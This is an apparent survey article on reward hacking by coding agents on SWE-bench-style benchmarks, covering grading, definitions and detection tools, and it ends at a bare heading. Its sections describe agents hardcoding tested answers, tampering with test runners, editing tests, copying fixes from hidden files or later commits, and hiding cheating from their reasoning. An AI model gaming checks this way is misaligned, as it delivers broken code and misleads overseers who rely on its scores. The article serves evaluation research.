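# Benchmarks for reward hacking in software-engineering agents, and what each design can detect

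## How a repository-level benchmark grades a bug fix

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Its developers usually evaluate it on a repository-level benchmark, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from software projects. Each task includes the project's entire code from before the bug was fixed or the feature was added. The agent edits the code, and its change counts as a solution if it passes a set of automated tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow.

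Tests check a program on only a few inputs, so a change can pass them and still be wrong. An agent can also sometimes make them pass in ways unrelated to the bug. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets the score without doing the task, and several groups have built benchmarks to detect it. Most of these benchmarks alter some part of the ordinary grading procedure.

### What a task contains

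Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, which stores every saved state of the files as a commit. A user who finds a problem opens an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge. Careful developers also add tests for the behaviour they repaired, and Jimenez and colleagues used such tests to build their benchmark. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. After they tried to install and run the code, 2,294 remained.

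Each surviving pull request becomes one task. The agent starts from the base commit, which is the state of the repository before the fix, and receives the issue text as its instruction. A script splits the pull request's changes into two patches. Edits to files whose path contains a word such as "test" form the test patch. All other edits form the reference patch, which is the human fix that the project merged (some papers call it the gold patch).

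An invented bug, small enough to print, makes this easier to follow. A library contains a function that turns a text such as "45m" into a number of minutes:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    minutes = {"d": 1440, "h": 60, "m": 1}
    number, unit = re.match(r"(\d+)([dhm])", text).groups()
    return int(number) * minutes[unit]
```

A user opens an issue: `parse_duration("1h30m")` returns 60, although the function should add up days, hours and minutes and return the total in minutes. The cause is `re.match`, which stops at the first pair of number and unit and drops the rest. The reference patch collects all the pairs and sums them, so that "1h30m" gives 90 and "1d2h" gives 1,560. The test patch adds two tests:

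```python
def test_ninety_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 90

def test_two_hours_fifteen():
    assert parse_duration("2h15m") == 135
```

Neither test checks days.

Jimenez and colleagues ran the test files of every candidate task twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the reference patch added. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests, and a task needs at least one. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, which detect fixes that break something else. Both new tests for `parse_duration` are fail-to-pass because the function returns 60 and 120 at the base commit. The pass-to-pass tests check a neighbouring function, `format_duration`, which turns minutes back into text, and they never call `parse_duration`. A median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of these tests come from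 files that the test patch changes, so the benchmark can miss damage elsewhere in the project even when the project has tests for it.

### From the instruction to a patch

The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent and grades the result. It first starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the project at its base commit and everything the project needs to run. The model works in the container through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and runs its commands. Some scaffolds offer separate tools for searching and editing, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line.

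The model receives the issue text, writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command. On the example bug, it might search for `parse_duration`, print the file, call the function on "1h30m" to confirm that it returns 60, rewrite the last two lines and call the function again. The full record of messages, commands, outputs and edits is the trajectory. A run ends when the model stops or its budget runs out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) allows 50 minutes per task and grades whatever changes exist at the deadline. The difference between the base commit and the edited files is the agent's patch. In the original SWE-bench procedure, the patch is the only part of the agent's work that the grader receives.

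The agent does not see the test patch, which adds the fail-to-pass tests to the repository only at grading time. It can run the tests that already exist at the base commit, including many of the pass-to-pass tests. Some other benchmarks show the agent the tests that decide its score, which allows shortcuts that SWE-bench prevents.

A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested models without an agent, putting the issue and a selection of files into a prompt and asking for a patch in one response. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024, GPT-4's results on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold of that kind to 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The scaffold's effect seems to have shrunk for strong models. When Dan and colleagues ran three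 open-weight models under three scaffolds each, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for the weaker Inkling. The SWE-bench website has a "Bash Only" view that keeps the scaffold fixed so that readers can compare only the models.

### The verdict

Grading starts from a clean copy of the code. In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues, the harness

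1. restores the repository to the base commit and installs the project;
2. applies the test patch;
3. applies the agent's patch, and if that fails, tries to repair the patch's formatting and apply it again;
4. runs the test files that the test patch touches and saves the printed log;
5. reads from the log whether each test passed or failed;
6. looks up every test on the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists.

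A task is "resolved" if all the listed tests passed. A listed test that is missing from the log counts as a failure, as does a patch that does not apply. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page states the same rule as two conditions. The fail-to-pass tests must show that the patch fixes the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests must show that it causes no regressions (breaks nothing that worked before). The benchmark score, or resolve rate, is the percentage of tasks resolved.

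Grading is all or nothing. A patch that repairs `parse_duration` but breaks one test of `format_duration` gets the same score as an empty patch. The harness doesn't compare the agent's patch with the reference patch, so the agent can solve the problem in its own way. No person reads the code. Behavior that the listed tests don't exercise, including everything `parse_duration` does with days, doesn't affect the result.

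### False passes and false failures

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that meets the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A grader can therefore err by accepting a wrong patch, which is a false pass, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false failure.

The example bug allows a false pass, because a patch that adds hours to minutes but ignores days satisfies both new tests, even though the issue also asks for days. Dan and colleagues found a real case in flipt, an open-source tool for turning software features on and off. The task called for a new cache layer, but the graded tests covered only its error paths. A cache would pass even if its write function did nothing and its read function always returned false.

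A task built on the scikit-learn library shows the opposite error. In the issue, a user pointed out that one function ignores its `copy` argument. The graded test requires the function to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The agent sees neither the discussion nor the test. OpenAI observed that an agent would find it nearly impossible to solve the task from the issue text, however sensible its repair.

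The two errors can hide each other in a score. Suppose that an agent writes a correct patch for a share *c* of the tasks, and that the tests reject a share *f* of its correct patches and accept a share *w* of its wrong ones. Then

score = *c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*w*.

Suppose 60% of an agent's patches are correct (*c* = 0.60), and the tests reject 10% of the correct patches (*f* = 0.10) and pass 20% of the wrong ones (*w* = 0.20). The score is then 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. That is close to the true 0.60, but about one in eight passing patches is wrong. Readers can't see this from the score alone, because *f* and *w* are unknown until someone examines the patches by other means.

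Routine validation does not supply those values either. Benchmark builders confirm that the reference patch passes the tests and that the unmodified code fails them, as Dan and colleagues did for all 642 tasks of their revised set. This checks only two versions of the code per task. An agent's patch nearly always produces a different version, and its result depends on how well the original test author covered the behaviour. Project developers write tests to protect a change they already understand, so they have little reason to consider patches that pass without fixing the bug, whether by accident or by design.

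### SWE-bench and its successors

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench's creators in August 2024 because it suspected that unfair tasks made models look weaker than they were. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three annotators looked at each task, and a serious objection from any of them excluded it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague instructions. The final set has 500 tasks.

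The screening was aimed mainly at false failures. Annotators rated whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, while tests that were easy to game came up only in an open comment field. In OpenAI's example of a good task, the issue describes a crash in the mathematics library SymPy on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the assertion that the developers added checks that same input. The annotators gave the tests the best possible mark, although a patch that recognised this one string and returned the expected answer would also satisfy the new assertion.

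SWE-bench Multilingual followed in 2025, with 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages. According to SWE-bench's announcement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of them, compared with 63% of the tasks in Verified. The data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) wanted harder problems because they had counted 161 tasks in Verified that needed a change of only one or two lines. The reference patches in SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and 276 come from the private code of startups. Scale AI is holding back the remaining 858 to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

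Pro also changes the instruction. People rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements drawn from what the tests check. Where the tests call a new function or class by name, the instruction includes that name. These additions reduce false failures, but they also give the agent more information about the hidden tests than a user's bug report would.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026) and withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July 2026 (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*), after audits found many faulty tasks in both. By then the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Developers still use this family of benchmarks; for example, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a model for scientific work, gives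 results on Pro and Multilingual. Dan and colleagues have since repaired the public part of Pro and cut it to 642 tasks, of which the best system resolves 99.4%.

### The same tests as a training reward

Developers also use tasks in this format to train models. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and adjusts the model to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. A computer must be able to calculate the reward without a human reader. It can do this by running the tests in the task's container and assigning 1 if the task is resolved and 0 otherwise. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark covering several programming languages, came with a separate collection of containerised tasks for this kind of training.

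Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the `parse_duration` bug. Two patches handle days, hours and minutes, one handles only hours and minutes, and five fail the tests. The three that pass each receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces the partial fix as strongly as each full fix. If the partial fix is easier to find, the model will produce it more often, and training will reinforce it more often. The value of *w* in the formula above tends to rise during training as the model learns which wrong patches pass the tests.

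An older method, training a model to imitate human fixes, avoids this incentive. Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model, SWE-Llama, this way. They collected 19,000 pull requests with their issues and trained on about 10,000 after leaving out the longest examples. Imitating merged patches doesn't reward a model for a wrong patch that happens to pass the tests, or for a good solution that no human wrote. A model trained with a test-based reward can find such solutions, but it can also find shortcuts. Dan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models tampered with their reward during training and concealed it.

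False failures add to the pressure. If the scikit-learn task were used for training, an honest repair would never earn a reward. The model would be rewarded only if it obtained the exact warning text from somewhere other than the issue, or bypassed the test that checks for it.

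## Six ways a patch can pass, and which count as reward hacking

An agent can pass the two tests for `parse_duration` without repairing the function, or by repairing it with a fix it didn't work out itself. Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as reward hacking. Some include an honest patch with a bug the agent didn't notice. Others include a correct patch if the agent looked it up or the model remembered it from training.

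### The proxy and the true objective

The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which the designer uses in its place. For a coding agent, the proxy reward is based on the graded tests. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward.

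To make this exact, they compare policies. A policy is a way of choosing actions, so two differently trained models follow two policies. Let *P*(*a*) be the average proxy reward that policy *a* earns and *T*(*a*) its average true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies *a* and *b* for which

*P*(*a*) < *P*(*b*) and *T*(*a*) > *T*(*b*).

In words, *b* scores higher although *a* does better work. Suppose one model fixes 70 of 100 bugs and fails the tests on the rest, while another fixes none but fakes a pass on all 100. The second model scores higher, so the tests are hackable.

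Leaving something out of the proxy doesn't always cause such a reversal. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means less cleaning overall. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning that room alone than for cleaning the other two. But harmless omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can choose actions at random in any proportion, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. In principle, practically any test suite is therefore hackable. The paper's definition depends on how the tests relate to the goal, regardless of what the agent knows or intends.

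*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter threshold, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. Suppose a model passes the tests in 60 of 100 runs before training, with 55 correct patches, and in 80 of 100 after training, with 67 correct patches. Its wrong but passing patches have risen from 5 to 13, but the model is not reward hacking by this definition because its correct patches have also increased.

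Both definitions take the true reward as given, but people want different things from a bug fix. A maintainer wants a parser that works and may not care where the code came from. A researcher predicting how a model will do on bugs nobody has fixed yet needs to know whether the model can write the repair itself. A company that lets an agent into its systems also cares whether it stays within its instructions.

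### The six patches on the example bug

A genuine fix finds every pair of number and unit and adds them up:

```python
pairs = re.findall(r"(\d+)([dhm])", text)
return sum(int(number) * minutes[unit] for number, unit in pairs)
```

An incomplete fix can differ from the genuine one by a single character. If the agent writes `[hm]` instead of `[dhm]`, both tests still pass, but "1d2h" returns 120 instead of 1,560. The patch also breaks "2d", which correctly returned 2,880 at the base commit and now returns 0.

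A special-cased fix puts a table of the tested strings in front of the old code:

```python
known = {"1h30m": 90, "2h15m": 135}
if text in known:
    return known[text]
```

Every other input still goes through the unfixed code below. The issue mentions "1h30m" but not "2h15m", so an agent could hardly write this table without having seen the tests.

In a copied fix, the agent finds the published patch, in later commits left in the container or on the web, and submits it as its own. In a remembered fix, the model reproduces the same patch from its training data. In the sixth patch, a tampered grade, the agent leaves the parser unchanged and adds code that makes the test runner report every test as passed. Skalse and colleagues treat corrupting the process that generates the reward in this way as a special case of reward hacking.

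| Patch | Result for "1h30m" | Result for "1d2h" | Origin of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 90 | 1,560 | the agent's own work |
| Incomplete fix | 90 | 120 | the agent's own work |
| Special-cased fix | 90 | 1,440 | answers taken from the tests |
| Copied fix | 90 | 1,560 | published patch |
| Remembered fix | 90 | 1,560 | training data |
| Tampered grade | 60 | 1,440 | no repair |

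Running the code on more inputs would expose the incomplete fix, the special-cased fix and the tampered grade. It can't tell the other three apart, and reading the patch may not help either, because a bug this small has few natural repairs and an agent that worked alone could write the reference patch word for word. Only the trajectory might show how the agent arrived at its patch.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking by what the designer would have to change, either a flawed reward or an environment that leaves open a way around the task. The two categories overlap. The incomplete fix exploits a flawed reward, since a test that included days would catch it. Copying and tampering exploit an open environment. The remembered fix fits neither category well, because even a better test would accept it, and the designer can't remove it from the environment when it is already in the model.

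### A hundred invented runs

Suppose that an agent attempts the bug 100 times in a carelessly built environment. The web is open, later commits are still in the repository, and a copy of the graded tests lies elsewhere on the disk. These numbers are invented, and real proportions vary widely between models and benchmarks. Twenty runs fail. The 80 that pass consist of

- 50 genuine fixes
- 10 incomplete fixes
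- 2 special-cased fixes
- 14 copied fixes
- 3 remembered fixes
- 1 tampered grade.

The benchmark score is 80, but only 67 of the passing patches are correct. The agent solved the bug independently in 50 of those runs and copied or remembered the fix in the other 17. The remaining 13 patches passed the tests but are incorrect.

For a maintainer deciding whether to trust a passing patch, the relevant count is 67. The count of 50, which excludes the 17 runs with a copied or remembered fix, is more useful to a researcher forecasting performance on unsolved bugs, but it may be too low. The agent took a shortcut in those 17 runs, but some of them might have ended in a genuine fix if it couldn't have used the published patch. To find out, the researcher would have to run the agent again with the shortcuts blocked.

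### Four definitions in use

In *SpecBench* by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), agents build whole programs from a written specification and a set of visible tests. Zhao and colleagues then run held-out tests that combine the specified features without adding requirements. They define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus that on the held-out tests, and they treat any positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests, regardless of where the code came from.

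*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) defines "agentic shortcutting" as an action that satisfies the benchmark's criteria without independently completing the task as intended. It sorts cases into four categories: getting material from the original project over the network, finding future commits in the local Git history, using memory of the project's code, and anything else exploitative, such as searching the disk for the hidden tests. Memory counts only when the agent acts on it, for example by writing the recalled code into a file, and not when the agent only reasons about what the published fix might look like.

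*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) also studies agents that search for the answer, but it treats recall as honest because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. It counts a run as reward hacking when the agent accesses information that is from after the base commit or that encodes the answer. It rates looking for the fix in later commits as low severity, recovering deleted commits from Git's internal storage as high, and scanning the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests as critical.

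*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) defines reward hacking by what the agent does. A run counts as reward hacking if the agent hardcodes an answer or changes the test files, even if its solution is correct. Reading the tests without editing them does not count.

These definitions give very different totals for the 80 passing runs. The totals in the table are based on four assumptions: the held-out tests include days, the tampering does not affect those tests, all 14 agents with a copied fix searched for it, and the two agents with special-cased fixes searched the disk for the tests.

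| Definition | Incomplete (10) | Special-cased (2) | Copied (14) | Remembered (3) | Tampered (1) | Runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 13 |
| Ludwig and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes | unclear | 19 or 20 |
| Gui | no | yes | yes | no | no | 16 |
| Gomez | no | yes | no | no | yes | 3 |

It is unclear whether Ludwig and colleagues would count a tampered grade as reward hacking, because their general definition covers it but their detailed instructions are about agents that look up solutions. Gui mentions changing tests as a known form of reward hacking, but his three-grade scale covers only attempts to obtain the answer.

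The special-cased fix is the only one of the six that all four definitions count as reward hacking, though for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues would count it because it fails on new inputs, and Gomez because it hardcodes the answers. Gui, like Ludwig and colleagues, would object to how the agent obtained the tests. If the benchmark had given the agent the tests, they might not count the same patch as reward hacking.

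The studies disagree about memory because they judge different things. Gui judges conduct, and nobody would accuse an engineer of cheating for remembering how a project fixed a bug. Ludwig and colleagues ask whether the score reflects independent problem-solving, and a remembered patch inflates it as much as a downloaded one. Their reason seems better for a benchmark score, but their rule is harder to apply. The judges have to find statements in the agent's reasoning, such as a claim to remember the project's code, so a model that recalls the patch without mentioning it will appear to have solved the problem independently.

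### Cases on the border

An agent might leave the `d` out of its pattern by mistake, try the function on "1h30m", get 90 and stop. Zhao and colleagues would count this run as reward hacking. They describe database programs that handled each kind of query separately but failed when a query combined them. They say the agent was not deliberately reward hacking there, but they count these programs because a developer who relies on the visible tests receives broken software either way. That is a good reason to measure the gap but a weaker reason to call all of it reward hacking, especially as they found deliberate exploits to be rare among the programs they inspected.

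An agent could also submit exactly the same patch after remarking in its trajectory that no test covers days, so it will leave them out. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Runs that score at least 0.3 count as attempts, a broad group that includes probing for solution files. Runs that score at least 0.85 count as exploits, in which the agent typically follows a strategy meant to pass the checks without making the intended repair. An exploit is successful if the run also earns the reward. Leaving out days deliberately fits the description of an exploit, while leaving them out by mistake does not. No test could distinguish the two cases, because the patches are identical.

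Researchers disagree about whether running `git log --all` is an attempt to cheat. The command lists the commits on every branch, and in a badly prepared repository these include commits made after the base commit. Ludwig and colleagues instruct their judges to treat the command as an attempt to cheat, because the agent may inspect only the base commit and earlier ones. Gui considers it ordinary engineering practice, since programmers use it routinely and any later commits it reveals are not its direct target. Both treat it as cheating if the agent sees a later commit about `parse_duration` and opens it to get the fix. But an agent that runs the command once and moves on counts as attempting a shortcut only under Ludwig and colleagues' rule, so readers should allow for this difference when comparing attempt rates from the two studies.

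Even a rule about commands has to account for context. One of Gui's tasks was to repair a build script that failed to link a library. Every model he tested queried the installed packages, which would normally receive his most severe grade. Gui thought these queries were better described as ordinary engineering, because the task required the agent to inspect the build configuration. Ludwig and colleagues' judges similarly accept a plain listing of branches or tags, but only if the agent's reasoning shows no intention to cheat and the agent doesn't combine the listing with a forbidden command.

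The instructions matter most when an agent searches the web. In their standard condition, Ludwig and colleagues told the agent to inspect the code, edit files other than tests and submit a patch. They neither allowed nor prohibited looking up solutions. But the judges were told that the agent must write its solution independently and that reading the original project "for any reason" is cheating, so they applied a rule the agent had not been given. A programmer with the same assignment would probably check whether the project had already fixed the bug, and many employers would expect her to.

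The UK AI Security Institute's definition of cheating doesn't settle this case. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026), the institute calls an action cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly disallowed and the model takes it to reach a goal by an unintended route. No rule disallowed the search, so whether it counts as cheating depends on what "scope" means. In Ludwig and colleagues' second condition, the prompt forbids the agent to consult the original project, later commits, hidden files or its own memory of the code, so a search breaks a stated rule.

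Instructions can also permit what would otherwise be the clearest abuse. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) varies a passage in the prompt. One version tells the model to reward hack whenever it can, to help test the environment. Another tells it that the only goal is to make the grading script pass and that the task description is merely a guide. The other two forbid reward hacking. An agent that falsifies the test result for `parse_duration` leaves the parser broken in all four cases, but it follows the first two versions of the prompt and disobeys the last two.

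### Whether reward hacking requires intent

The case for requiring intent is that people want the label to tell them whether an agent lacks skill or is willing to exploit gaps in checking. An agent that forgets days needs better programming skills or better tests to check its work, but one that leaves them out because nobody will check may do the same in other work, and more skill will not fix that. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues along these lines about models that exploited bugs in scoring code. METR found that the models showed awareness that users would not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. It concluded that they had understood the task and seemed misaligned with the user's goals.

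A definition of reward hacking that leaves out intent can also cover useful work. Gomez gave eight models programming-contest problems whose checkers rejected some valid answers or contained wrong data. Across four experimental conditions, the agents edited the test files in 95 runs. The submitted solution was correct in 70 of these runs, and only 10 had a wrong solution that passed because of the edit. The other 15 were wrong solutions that did not pass or cases that Gomez could not settle. All 95 count as reward hacking under her definition. In the condition without any countermeasure, 85 of 360 runs (23.6%) counted as reward hacking, including 30 in which the agent edited the tests but submitted a correct solution. Excluding those 30 would lower the rate to about 15%.

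Gomez gives reasons for counting them anyway. A researcher can set a rule about acts before the experiment, whereas a rule about outcomes depends on who later decides which solutions are correct. Workplace policies also tend to prohibit acts, so an employee who changes tests she was told not to change has broken the rule even if her program works. The agents disclosed the edit in their submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 runs, though an honest engineer who corrects a faulty test would normally say so.

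Other arguments against requiring intent come from the score's purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, says that an evaluation's tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. This statement concerns the evaluator's intent, not the agent's. If 13 of 80 passing patches are wrong, the score overstates the number of working repairs by 13, whatever the agent intended. The agent's intent makes no difference to a training reward either.

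Intent is also hard to establish. The most direct evidence is the model's written reasoning, but Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that models in the AI Security Institute's study often did not discuss their cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. A measure that depends on such statements would make a model look better just for writing less down.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tried to infer intent from behaviour. They hid the solutions to text-based games in a file system that the models could access while playing, and recorded a hack whenever a model opened a solution file. They argue that many of these hacks were deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and because a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. The repetition is weaker evidence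 than it looks, because the standard prompt told the models to follow the game's rules but not whether they could read other files. A model that returned to a useful file may have thought it was allowed to. Some hacking continued when the prompt explicitly forbade it, which is stronger evidence of intent. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a planted bug by accident.

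For benchmark results, it therefore seems better to establish first whether the patch is correct, where it came from and what the instructions allowed, and to report intent separately where the trajectory supports a finding. Gomez's data make this partly possible. She counts every edited test file as reward hacking but also reports how many of those runs ended in a correct solution, so a reader who prefers another definition can recount. Ludwig and colleagues report memory as its own category, so a reader who agrees with Gui about recall can exclude it. The correction is only approximate, because one run can fall into several categories.

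## Wrong fixes that pass because the tests are weak

An agent can write the incomplete fix for `parse_duration` without trying to cheat. The patch passes because the agent and the developer who wrote the graded tests both overlooked days.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task was to change how the function `escape()` formats its output. A second function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that formatting before it processes links, so the reference patch changes both. The agent Trae changed only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the graded tests never call `urlize()`.

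### Running the tests a project already has

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran all the other test files on the 877 passing patches that three agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's, ignoring tests of coding style and rerunning the rest 20 times to remove any that fail at random. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed this check, which lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points.

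The patch broke parsing of "2d", so this check would catch the incomplete fix if any test in the project, such as one for the library's calendar, parsed that value. If no test in the project uses days, someone has to write one.

### Adding new tests

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write additional tests. The model receives the issue, the original test patch and an outline of the project, and chooses the files, functions and lines where the new tests belong. UTBoost then runs these tests on the reference patch and on each agent patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the code and decide whether the original tests missed something.

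One of the weak tests they found was in seaborn, a plotting library. An issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data, but the original test covered only data with values missing from both `x` and `y`. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one with a value missing only from `x`.

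The researchers found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, they found 23 such tasks, and 170 of the 599 passing patches (28.4%) failed. These percentages cover only tasks known to have weak tests, so they provide little evidence about passing patches in general.

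The study's total of 345 wrongly accepted patches also includes some that passed because the test harness parsed its log incorrectly, for example by treating a comment as the name of a test. On the December 2024 leaderboards, correcting the weak tests and the parsing errors changed 11 of 45 positions on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but the corrections left them tied at 53.6%.

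### Comparing behaviour with the reference patch

UTBoost writes tests for the issue and then checks whether any patch fails them. PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues' tool, searches for an input that makes the two patches behave differently. It traces which functions the project's tests call on the way to the changed code and selects up to ten of them. It then gives a language model both patches and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff keeps the test only if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other. For the incomplete fix, a call with "1d2h" would reveal the difference.

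PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patches. But a difference isn't always an error. Suppose someone calls `parse_duration("soon")`. The reference patch finds no pairs and returns 0, while an agent's patch might raise an error, which many programmers would prefer. The issue doesn't mention invalid text, so nobody can say which patch is right.

Such cases were common. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and six fixed only part of the problem. From this sample, and from the failures on the projects' own tests, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that resolve rates were about six percentage points too high. If all the undecided patches were wrong,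 the same calculation would put the first figure at about 31%.

The effect on rankings also depends on whether patches that behave differently are counted as wrong. Learn-by-interact resolved 60.2% of the tasks and OpenHands 53.0%. Removing every patch that behaved differently would shrink the gap from 7.2 points to 2.2, but some of those patches may be correct. All three agents are old, and the best resolved 62.2% of Verified. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes of this kind, or subtler ones.

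### Testing the tests with deliberately wrong patches

Both methods need patches from agents before they can find a weak test. Li and colleagues' tool, PROBE, looks for weak tests beforehand. It makes small changes to the reference patch, some by fixed rules and some with a language model, and runs the original tests on each altered version. One rule changes a piece of text in the code, so in the example it could turn `[dhm]` into `[hm]`. That is exactly the incomplete fix, and both tests would still pass. PROBE would then prompt a model to write a test that the reference patch passes and the altered version fails. It also rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour and discards any new test that fails on the rewritten code.

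On 77% of the tasks in Verified, at least one altered version passed all the original tests. The share of tasks that agents wrongly pass may be lower, because they may never write a wrong patch that the tests fail to catch. PROBE produced usable new tests for 211 tasks, and these reduced the resolve rates of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, obtained a much larger effect. Boxi Yu, who led the UTBoost study, also led this one. The procedure has two stages, both using GPT-5:

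1. The model writes tests for the issue, loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, and adds tests for related lines of code that no test has run.
2. The model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch really behaves differently from the reference patch. SWE-ABS then adds tests that reject the wrong patches, and loosens tests that reject equivalent ones.

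The second stage accounted for most of the full method's gain over plain test generation. New tests written without either refinement rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 tasks. Better coverage raised that number to 198, and adding the wrong patches raised it to 251, half of the benchmark.

The researchers applied the final tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), whereas UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Resolve rates fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Trae with a ByteDance model fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the average fall was 16.5 points, so harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. However, the sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the comparison with Verified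 is loose.

It is harder to say how many of the 2,184 patches were really wrong. The researchers examined 100 of them and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Most of the rest had smaller errors, such as mishandled types. But whether a patch is wrong can be a matter of opinion. In one Django task, the developers asked for a different way of passing a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches failed the new test because they didn't convert a password given as a number into text. The reference patch converts it, but a developer could reasonably regard numeric passwords as outside the request.

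An inspection of all 500 tasks also found 53 for which SWE-ABS had written tests tied to the reference patch. The researchers corrected or removed these tests before calculating the main results. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches wrongly rejected. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, so nearly a quarter of the rejected patches come from tasks for which SWE-ABS had at first written faulty tests.

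*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Language models labelled passing patches as wrong when they could confirm the error with a counterexample, and these counterexamples became 493 new tests for 143 tasks. As a rough check on how often people agree with such verdicts, two of the researchers judged 15 of the labelled patches without knowing the models' verdicts. One considered 10 of them wrong and the other 12.

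The 7.8% from the projects' own tests is the hardest figure to dispute, because developers wrote those tests for behaviour they wanted to keep, but it excludes errors that no developer had tested for. For agents of that generation, 10% to 20% seems a fair estimate of the share of wrong patches, though the upper end relies heavily on using a language model to determine what each issue required.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

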